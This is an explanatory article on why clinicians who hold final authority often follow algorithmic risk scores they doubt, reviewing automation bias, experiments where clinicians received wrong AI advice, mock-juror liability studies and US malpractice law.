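# Why clinicians who keep the final decision often defer to algorithmic scores

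## What does it mean for a clinician to be in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who must review or approve an automated recommendation before it takes effect. In medicine that person is usually a clinician, and the recommendation usually comes from clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, scores or recommendations. In an interview with Michigan Law, W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, gave the example of software that reads a photograph of a skin lesion and returns a diagnosis of "precancerous". There is a human in the loop only if a dermatologist has to confirm the finding. This review is a standard safeguard against software errors. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians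 review and approve the output of artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone acts on it.

Suppose a patient with chronic back pain has taken the same dose of an opioid for six years without trouble. At her next appointment, the clinic's software shows a high risk score, which is an estimate, computed from patient data, of how likely she is to overdose. Her prescriber can see that the score rose because three doctors wrote her prescriptions this year, two of them colleagues covering his two-month leave. He thinks the score is misleading, and no law obliges him to follow it, but he cuts her dose anyway. If he kept the dose and she overdosed, he would have to explain to a court or a licensing board why he prescribed against a high score.

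Keeping the dose unchanged would have been an override, which is a clinician's decision to act against a recommendation or score. The prescriber had formal control, the legal or procedural power to make the final decision, but not real control, which also requires the information, skill, time and freedom from penalty to use that power.

Four parts of American law and record-keeping explain his worry. Malpractice is professional negligence. A patient who suffers harm can sue the clinician for money, and the court considers whether the clinician met the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician. A doctor also needs a medical licence to practise, and the state board that grants it can restrict, suspend or revoke it. To prescribe opioids and other controlled drugs, a doctor must also be registered with the federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A doctor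 who loses that registration can still practise but cannot prescribe those drugs. Finally, a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) is a state database of the controlled drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. Clinicians use it to look up their patients, and regulators and police can use it too, under rules that vary by state. The records that raise a patient's score can therefore also show an investigator what her doctor prescribed.

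### Five conditions for real control

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that it is fair to hold a person responsible for a decision that an algorithm helped to make only if the person has "power, information, judgment, and time". The invented case suggests a fifth condition, freedom from penalty. Different pressures remove different conditions.

- Access to the basis of the recommendation. The clinician has to see which facts about the patient produced the score and roughly how much each one counted. A vendor that keeps its formula secret removes this condition. So does a model too complex for anyone to explain.
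- Competence to judge it. Medical knowledge alone won't do, because the clinician also has to know what the software measures and where it tends to fail. Lack of training removes this condition, and long reliance on the software can wear it away through what engineers call "skill fade".
- Time. Full waiting rooms and constant alerts take it away.
- Authority to act. An employer can require a supervisor's signature for any override, or an insurer can refuse to pay for the treatment the clinician chose. The clinician still has an opinion, but somebody else's decision takes effect.
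- Freedom from penalty for a reasonable override. Malpractice suits, licence investigations, the loss of DEA registration and bad marks from an employer all threaten it. They can do so while the other conditions hold, as they did for the prescriber, who knew why the score had risen, understood what it measured, had time to think and could have signed the prescription.

Recent lists of what clinicians need to oversee AI tend to leave out freedom from penalty. Duke Health's *Comment*, a summary of a 2026 commentary on medical AI, names knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* has a similar list and usefully adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is down. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervention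 requires the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry out the action.

Freedom from penalty is distinct from authority, because authority determines whether a decision takes effect, while a penalty comes afterwards, sometimes years later. In Toro-Tobon's example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. The doctor can override the tool, but must then complete extra documentation, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and faces liability for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Accepting the flag may put the patient through an unnecessary procedure.

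The condition covers only reasonable overrides. A doctor who carelessly ignores a correct warning should expect consequences, and real control does not require otherwise. The condition is also a matter of degree, because penalties range from two minutes of typing to the loss of a licence, and most of the interesting cases fall in between.

### Automation bias and algorithmic deference

One reason clinicians can accept bad advice is automation bias, an error of judgment in which people accept automated advice without giving due weight to contrary evidence. Price explains this bias in the Michigan Law interview by saying that users learn to defer to a system that does a pretty good job over time. A clinician with this bias believes the score, or at least doesn't question it.

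Algorithmic deference is following a recommendation one doubts in order to avoid blame or penalty. The prescriber in the invented case judged his patient correctly but followed the recommendation to protect himself.

A hospital's log would show a high score and a reduced dose whether the clinician formed a view and then deferred to the score or never formed a view at all. A manager therefore cannot tell from a low override rate which of these happened, or whether the software was simply right. To find out, someone would have to learn what the clinician thought before acting. The two cases may also become harder to distinguish over time, since a doctor who always follows the score has less and less reason to form his own view.

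Training could plausibly reduce automation bias by teaching clinicians what kinds of error to expect and reminding them to look at contrary evidence. Michigan Medicine runs a programme of this sort, though Price points out that many practising physicians trained before any such teaching existed. He does not expect training to be enough. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, he thinks gaps in knowledge will narrow as medical schools add lessons on AI, but automation bias will continue to cloud judgment in high-pressure situations.

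A prescriber who makes the final decision can still have a personal incentive to follow a score when he thinks doing so is worse for the patient. Suppose the score favors cutting a patient's dose. The prescriber puts the chance of an overdose at *p* if he keeps the dose, and the chance of comparably serious harm at *q* if he cuts it. He thinks *q* is larger, so keeping the dose is better for the patient. Let *O* be the personal penalty he faces if harm follows an override, and *F* the penalty if harm follows obedience to the score. His expected penalty is *p* × *O* for overriding and *q* × *F* for following, so following is better for him whenever *O*/*F* is greater than *q*/*p*. For example, if he thinks cutting the dose is five times as likely to cause harm, he is still better off cutting it when the penalty for harm after an override is more than five times as large.

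Better training changes *p* and *q*, but not *O* or *F*. A doctor who learns that the score is a poor predictor might halve his estimate of *p*, which raises the threshold from five to ten and might change his decision in a close case. But if nobody ever penalises doctors for a patient's untreated pain, *F* is close to zero and no realistic amount of training will change the decision. Teaching about the law is the exception. A doctor who overestimates the danger of an override may worry less after learning the true risk, but only if that risk is small.

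*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) describes mock consultations in Britain, covering diabetes and obstetrics, in which practising clinicians used a simulated AI tool and actors played the patients. Both groups believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, though courts may see it differently. This belief alone wouldn't favour following the tool, because equal blame either way makes *O* and *F* equal in the formula, and the choice then depends on the patient's interest. Deference requires a difference between *O* and *F*, such as the extra justification that Toro-Tobon's endocrinologist has to give for an override.

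### What the human is there to do

We can't judge whether a clinician in the loop is doing the job without knowing what role they are meant to play. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers rarely specify the role, and they describe nine, which can overlap.

The clinician's most obvious role is to correct errors. An output may be plainly wrong, or it may be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available, but a Jehovah's Witness may refuse them. A human may also correct for bias in the data. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, a Michigan state system that accused people of unemployment fraud. Its accusations were wrong in 93 percent of cases without human review and in 44 percent of cases with it. The two groups of cases may have differed in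 other ways, but human review seems to help a good deal while still missing many errors.

Another of the clinician's roles is to justify decisions. People subject to a decision want reasons they can accept or contest, and many algorithms cannot supply them. A clinician can give reasons if she understands how the algorithm produced its recommendation. If she doesn't, Crootof and colleagues regard her explanation as little more than an after-the-fact rationalisation.

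A clinician may also be in the loop so that someone is responsible for the outcome. Crootof and colleagues accept this role for a person with the power, information, judgment and time to decide. They object when the person cannot meaningfully affect the result and only takes the blame, a position Lawton and colleagues call a "liability sink".

The remaining six roles are taking over when the system fails, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, standing in as proof that someone acted on the risk, slowing the process down, preserving jobs, and linking the system to its users. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are there as stand-ins. *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet*, similarly describes human review in health care as symbolic reassurance more than protection.

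These roles can conflict. The prescriber in the invented case failed to correct a misleading score but still filled the responsibility role, because his name is on the prescription. Price (2024), in *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop*, adds that the parties often want different things. A designer may want the physician to raise the system's overall accuracy, a patient wants the physician to put that patient's outcome first, and physicians may want to stay in charge partly for job security and prestige. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3 percent of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. That is strong support for human oversight, but it doesn't show which of these roles the patients had in mind.

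### Why oversight ends at the bedside

In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues more broadly that the governance of medical AI relies on the clinician even where it appears to rely on someone else. He starts from two layers of oversight, central and local.

Central governance means national bodies, above all the FDA, which had authorised more than 1,350 AI-enabled devices by January 2026. Congress exempted decision-support software from the FDA's authority if it only informs clinicians and gives them enough information to evaluate its recommendations. The exemption therefore depends on clinicians doing that evaluation, and Price doubts that they always will. Health professionals are short of time and tired of computer work, and some will accept the first item on a ranked list.

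Local governance exists because the same software performs differently in different places. The Regulatory Review describes one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had picked up features of the original hospital's physical environment. Performance also changes over time. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that sepsis prediction systems got much worse in 2020, when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. Hospitals can't rely on a device's paperwork to reveal such problems. In a study of 903 authorised devices that Price cites, fewer than one in three had performance reported by sex, and under a quarter had it reported by age. Hospitals therefore have to do their own testing, which takes expertise and staff. Smaller and poorer hospitals often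 can't spare either, so they rely on their clinicians instead.

So both layers leave the remaining problems to the clinician treating the patient. Price thinks clinicians are badly placed to handle them because they are short of time, prone to automation bias and often untrained in how these systems fail. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many cases. A slow decline in accuracy shows up across many cases, but a doctor who sees one patient at a time may never notice it. In other places, there is no expert to check the tool. Price says a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work loses most of its value if an ophthalmologist has to check every answer.

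Price would give clinicians narrower and clearer tasks and, in the longer run, have regulators test systems that work without constant expert review. But removing the clinician can also remove information the system lacks. In the invented case, only the prescriber knew that the extra names in the record were colleagues covering his leave. The case also falls outside most of Price's diagnosis, which concerns what clinicians can notice and check. This prescriber had noticed and checked, but he cut the dose because of what might happen to him if he overrode the score.

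## How often do clinicians follow a wrong recommendation?

Researchers have tested whether clinicians doubt wrong recommendations in the first place by deliberately giving them incorrect software advice. The results vary widely. In one simulation, intensive-care doctors failed to stop 17 percent of unsafe doses. A group made up mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, and inexperienced radiologists misread about 80 percent of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

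### The mammography experiment

In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

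| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers misread more than half of the wrongly labelled images. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts this as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not as an estimate of how often it misleads them in routine screening.

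In practice, bad advice causes errors at a rate of roughly *e* × *f*, where *e* is how often the software is wrong and *f* is how often clinicians follow it when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues set *e* at 30 percent, far above the error rate of tools in clinical use, and measured something closer to *f*. We can't just combine their *f* with a realistic *e*, because *f* probably depends on *e*. A radiologist who sees an error in every third or fourth case has a chance to become suspicious, while one who sees an error once a month may have stopped looking, which would make the experiment's figure too low for practice. But the figure could also be too high, because no patient's care depended on the readings and the radiologists may have checked less carefully than they do at work.

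Results from real screening are more encouraging. Sánchez also describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their mammograms. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading, and they correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong recommendations, but any harm from this was smaller than the benefit of the AI support.

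Readers can also miss a cancer because the software failed to flag it. In an eye-tracking study in the same review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. Still, the study compared the same readers with and without AI, which the mammography experiment could not do because every image came with a suggestion.

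*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* made the same kind of comparison with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23 percent of the scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent without AI. Moderately experienced readers fell from 60 to 47 percent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be due to chance.

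### Newer trials of bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, tested whether doctors are protected from a chatbot's errors when they can choose whether to consult it. In the 2025 experiment in Pakistan, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

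Physicians with clean advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If those errors didn't affect scores on the other three, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that the physicians with flawed advice would have done better alone. Sánchez points out that it also doesn't show that training is useless, because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

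Intensive-care doctors did much better in a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues asked 38 physicians to set doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Each physician chose the doses, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and then chose again. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses. The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92 percent also counts unsafe cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion, which would probably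 have caught the error.

The conditions favoured the doctors. They had no time pressure, the errors were large, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively, on patients as they came in. Even so, rejecting a dose didn't necessarily make them immune to it. Festor and colleagues also measured how far each physician moved towards the advice:

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

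A doctor who first chose 10 units, saw a recommendation of 30 and settled on 14 would score 0.2, because she moved 4 units across a gap of 20. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. So a doctor may reject an extreme dose and still shift her own towards it, and if she moves the same fraction of the way, a more distant recommendation changes her dose by more. A hospital that counted only rejected recommendations would miss these shifts.

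The advice in these studies was invented or altered. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) instead used a working model that had done well in laboratory tests but poorly on X-rays from a real hospital. It was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. The 94 participants, 54 of them student radiographers and the rest qualified, each judged three examinations. They gave their own answer, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the model, then its diagnosis with a percentage confidence, and could change their answer along the way. Recording the first answer made it possible to distinguish participants who were misled by the AI from those who were already wrong. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but it didn't help when the model was wrong, or when students looked at images that showed disease. Participants reported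 less trust in the AI by the end.

Clinicians sometimes accept recommendations they trust less. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and nine physicians through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases and accepted or rejected an AI recommendation for each. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about 16 percent of the correct ones (112 of 680). Their trust in the wrong recommendations was about three-quarters of a point lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale.

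These participants had some ability to tell good advice from bad. They made the right choice in 942 of 1,428 decisions, or 66 percent, while rejecting every recommendation would have been right 52 percent of the time. But they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct, so they could have noticed that the tool was wrong about half the time. Most were nurses, who don't usually make diagnoses, and the researchers could not verify anyone's credentials, so the 50 percent figure is weak evidence about doctors. The finding that people accept advice they trust less is more interesting, but it is an average, and some participants may have fully trusted the wrong recommendations they accepted.

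Physicians can also struggle to learn from outcomes that contradict a tool. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a drug and the other half less sensitive. In both groups, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent recovered without it, so the labels did not predict who would benefit from it. The physicians saw whether each patient recovered, but still gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

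In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, since 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians again favoured the "highly sensitive" patients, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for them and 47.2 for the rest. Wrong labels like these can persist because a doctor who rarely treats one group sees little evidence of how well the treatment works there. Vinas and colleagues concede that relying on the labels may have been sensible, since the disease and the drug were imaginary and participants had no medical knowledge to draw on. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend, because the physicians gave them after seeing 60 outcomes.

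### When clinicians ignore the software

Other clinicians rarely give up a correct answer when the software is wrong. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from benign to malignant. The dermatologists rated each lesion once alone and again after seeing the rating of an AI that they knew was about 80 percent accurate. The AI was wrong on five of the lesions. In 569 instances, a dermatologist answered correctly and then saw wrong advice, and in 82 of those (14 percent) the dermatologist abandoned the correct answer.

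The same dermatologists followed good advice just as rarely. In 1,384 instances they started with a wrong answer and saw a correct one from the AI, and they switched to it in 139, about 10 percent. Their average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 63 percent, while copying the AI every time would have given them 79 percent. Answers near the middle of the scale counted as wrong, which makes the dermatologists look somewhat worse than they were, but they clearly gained very little from a tool that was better at the task. They were able to reject advice, which real control requires, but when they disagreed with the AI, it was right most of the time.

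Sánchez reviews a trial of 50 physicians that found a similar loss. On complex written cases, physicians who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, those who could not scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that physicians prompted the model badly or dismissed correct answers that clashed with their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

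Clinicians also disregard hospital alerts, often with good reason. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In a study that Sánchez also cites, covering 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A nurse who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven times in eight, but would also have dismissed the alerts for patients who did have sepsis. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, warn that frequent false alarms reduce clinicians' trust and slow their responses.

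A high override rate for alerts is poor evidence of independent judgment. Clinicians may be examining each alert and finding most of them useless, or they may have stopped reading them. To tell which, a hospital would have to check whether clinicians override true alerts less often than false ones.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is how hard the advice is to check. An extreme dose can be compared with the patient's blood pressure and the doctor's own training. Checking a suggested mammogram category is much harder because it means reading the image again. Sánchez proposes a similar explanation for why AI helps more with detection than with diagnosis. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the software has marked, but testing a fluent diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. The dermatologists don't fit this explanation well, because they ignored the AI even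 though their 63 percent accuracy suggests they found the lesions hard. Choudhury and colleagues likewise found that participants trusted the AI less on cases they considered difficult.

When clinicians see the advice may matter more. The dermatologists and the intensive-care doctors both gave an answer before seeing any advice, and both groups mostly kept to their own view when the advice was bad. In the mammography experiment, the nurse-dominated study and the experiments with imaginary patients, participants saw the software's advice along with the case. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. But the studies that asked for an answer first also differed from the rest in many other ways, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

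Experience generally reduces reliance, as it did in the mammography and aneurysm studies and among the dermatologists. In intensive care, however, junior and senior doctors did not differ significantly in how many unsafe doses they stopped. The juniors asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the seniors, which may have made up for what they didn't know. Long use of AI could also erode doctors' skills and make them less able to catch its mistakes. In a Polish study of colonoscopy that Sánchez describes, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of unassisted procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of unassisted procedures in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the fall.

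Volume and clinical stakes probably matter too. A clinician who sees one recommendation per patient has time to think about it, while one who gets dozens of alerts in a shift needs a quick rule, which is usually to dismiss them. The stakes may favour acceptance when the software reports possible disease. Rejecting a true aneurysm finding may leave the patient to have a stroke, which is worse than the extra test that follows from accepting a false one. None of these experiments varied the stakes while holding everything else constant, so we don't know how much the stakes affect how often clinicians follow recommendations.

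### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If clinicians follow bad advice because they can't see the reasons behind it, showing them those reasons might help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or with how the software displayed its uncertainty. In 38 of those 53, explanations such as heatmaps, similar past cases or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, some formats increased mental effort or led users to rely too much on the AI. These groups overlap because a study could find a benefit from one format and harm from another.

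Clinicians' average accuracy can improve without their getting better at detecting an AI's errors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images of moles and melanomas. Explanations in terms that dermatologists use raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on melanomas and on harmless moles) by 2.8 points over the same kind of AI without explanations. This is a real benefit, but it could have come entirely from dermatologists accepting more correct advice.

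To tell whether explanations help people catch errors, we need to know how often clinicians accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, these rates were about 84 and 50 percent, a gap of 34 points. A useful explanation widens the gap. An explanation that raises both rates equally only makes the software more persuasive, though average accuracy will still rise if the tool is usually right. Researchers can distinguish these effects by varying the explanation and the correctness of the advice separately.

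Explanations do not seem to help clinicians catch wrong advice. Festor and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 of their physicians, who looked at unsafe recommendations more than at safe ones but did not look more at the explanations, or at the patient's chart or monitor to work out what was wrong. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from the number alone. The radiographers saw a heatmap for every image, but this feedback did not help them when the model was wrong. In the research that Columbia describes, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came before their own judgment.

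Part of the problem is that many explanations do not show the actual reasons for a model's output. Sánchez notes that methods such as heatmaps usually approximate the model's reasoning after it has made its prediction, and that two methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A clinician who checks such an explanation may be checking something that had little to do with the result. Explanations that reflect how the model works avoid this problem, as do simple scores whose components the clinician can read and dispute.

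### Nobody in these studies could be sued

The opioid prescriber in the invented case would have passed most of these tests, since he knew that the score was misleading. He deferred because he faced a larger personal penalty for harm after overriding the score (*O*) than for harm after following it (*F*). Participants in the experiments faced no lawsuit, licensing board or employer, so *O* and *F* were both zero in legal and professional terms. When they followed wrong advice, it was because they believed it, couldn't judge it or didn't check it. The studies therefore measure automation bias and lack of knowledge, and barely test algorithmic deference.

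Choudhury and colleagues came closest to attaching a penalty. Their participants lost ten points for accepting a wrong recommendation and ten for rejecting a correct one. Because the penalties were equal, they gave participants no reason to follow advice against their own judgment. The researchers could test deference with a small change, deducting 50 points for rejecting a correct recommendation and only five for accepting a wrong one, and asking participants beforehand what they privately thought the diagnosis was. If acceptance rose while the private opinions stayed the same, the increase would be due to deference.

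Other research does little to fill this gap. Strong and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed often discussed accountability but rarely tested it. According to Sánchez, the claim that AI makes doctors order more defensive tests is an untested hypothesis. Experiments with mock jurors examine how a court might treat an override, and interviews with prescribers record what they fear, but neither measures how often a clinician follows a score she believes is wrong.

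Fear of blame could make clinicians follow wrong recommendations more or less often than they do in the laboratory. An intensive-care doctor who gave an obviously dangerous dose because a screen recommended it would face serious consequences, so *F* is high and the law gives her a further reason to refuse. For the opioid prescriber, by contrast, *F* may be close to zero. Whether penalties encourage or discourage deference depends on how courts, boards and employers treat each kind of mistake.

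## What happens in court when a clinician disagrees with an algorithm?

Suppose the opioid prescriber had kept his patient's dose the same despite her high risk score, and she had then overdosed and survived with brain damage. To win a negligence suit against him in the United States, she would have to prove that he owed her a duty of care, that he breached it, and that the breach caused her harm.

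Duty is the obligation to take reasonable care of someone. The prescriber was treating her, so nobody would dispute that he had one.

Breach means that he fell below the standard of care. Each side normally calls expert witnesses, and the jury decides which to believe. The logged score shows that he had a warning before she came to harm. Her lawyer will ask why he ignored it, and he can answer that the extra prescribers were colleagues covering his leave.

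The jury's verdict may depend on which version of the standard of care the court uses. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* contrasts two. The older standard is what a reasonable practitioner in the same specialty would do. The newer one comes from a 2024 text by the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often influence courts. It is what similar providers regard as competent, and customary practice may fall short of that. Under the newer standard, a doctor could lose for ignoring a score, or for following a bad one, even if most colleagues do the same.

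Causation means that the breach led to the injury. If the prescriber rejected the algorithm's recommendation, the patient's lawyer can use it to argue specifically what the prescriber should have done instead. The patient still has to show that a lower dose would probably have prevented the overdose. The last element, harm, is an injury that the court can compensate with money, such as brain damage.

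If he had lowered the dose and that had injured her, she would have to prove the same four things. But the log would show that he had acted on a warning, which would help him argue that he had not breached his duty of care.

Software can leave a lasting record of a disagreement. *Radiologist burnout* (2026) notes that some institutions permanently keep the AI's findings with the patient's images. According to MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*, the questions in a malpractice case may include whether the clinician overrode the AI, why, and whether they documented their reasoning. Mello advises clinicians to record why they accept recommendations as well as why they reject them. A note about the covering colleagues would be more convincing if the prescriber had written it before the overdose.

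### Standard advice and unusual advice

An AI's advice can match or depart from standard care, and the doctor can accept or reject that advice. Price and two co-authors argued in 2019 that American law favours standard care in all four combinations, so a doctor who accepts unusual advice takes a legal risk even if the advice is good. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether potential jurors judge doctors that way.

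In 2020, about 2,000 US adults each read one version of a case about a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI tool recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg every three weeks), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023 (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

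| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment given | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The doctor got the most protection from accepting standard advice and no similar protection from rejecting nonstandard advice, even though the patient then received ordinary treatment. In 2020 participants rated a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice lower than one who accepted it, but in 2023 the two ratings were statistically equivalent.

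A doctor who rejects the advice also gives a different treatment, so these comparisons mix the effect of disagreeing with the AI and the effect of the treatment. We can separate the two by comparing doctors who gave the same treatment. In 2020, agreeing with the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points whether the treatment was standard (5.77 against 4.55) or nonstandard (5.09 against 3.87). Giving standard care raised it by only 0.68. By 2023 both effects were smaller, at 0.42 points for agreeing with the AI and 0.29 for giving standard care.

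Tobia and colleagues excluded about a third of the people who completed the survey, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but found the same pattern with everyone included. A more serious limitation is that real jurors hear expert witnesses, and a judge can end a case before trial if nobody could reasonably dispute that the doctor gave standard care. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care is therefore probably safer from liability than these ratings suggest.

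The experiment also included no cases in which a doctor was right to reject the AI's advice. Such cases rarely reach real courts either, because a patient whose doctor prevented an injury by rejecting bad advice usually has no reason to sue.

Replacing jurors with doctors might not remove the preference for following AI. German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. These physicians were more lenient overall than the American public, but they still rated a doctor who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. They all came from four academic hospitals and may not resemble the experts courts appoint.

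It isn't obvious which row of the table describes the opioid prescriber. If the experts agree that keeping a stable patient's dose is standard care, he rejected nonstandard advice. If they agree that a high score calls for a lower dose, he rejected standard advice, which is the worst of the four positions.

### When the AI flags what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist facing a lawsuit from a patient or the patient's family over a missed abnormality. Some read about a brain bleed and others about lung cancer. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) gives the question every participant answered: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" Answering no meant siding with the plaintiff.

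The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had missed the abnormality, the disclosed figure was that 1 percent of its negative results are wrong. If the AI had flagged it, the figure was that 50 percent of its positive results are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff:

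| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI missed it too, error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it, error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were much harsher on the radiologist when an AI had flagged the brain bleed than when there was no AI. If the AI had missed the bleed, it made no significant difference unless participants learned how rarely it missed things. Disclosing the error rates had a large effect in the brain bleed case, but the effects in the cancer case were 6 and 7 points, which could be chance with only about 130 people in each group.

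In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains the penalty by saying that people often think AI is magic and gets everything right. That would explain why the penalty shrank when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. But part of the penalty may be fair, because a flag is a reason to look again. A radiologist who missed the bleed despite a flag arguably did worse than one who had no warning.

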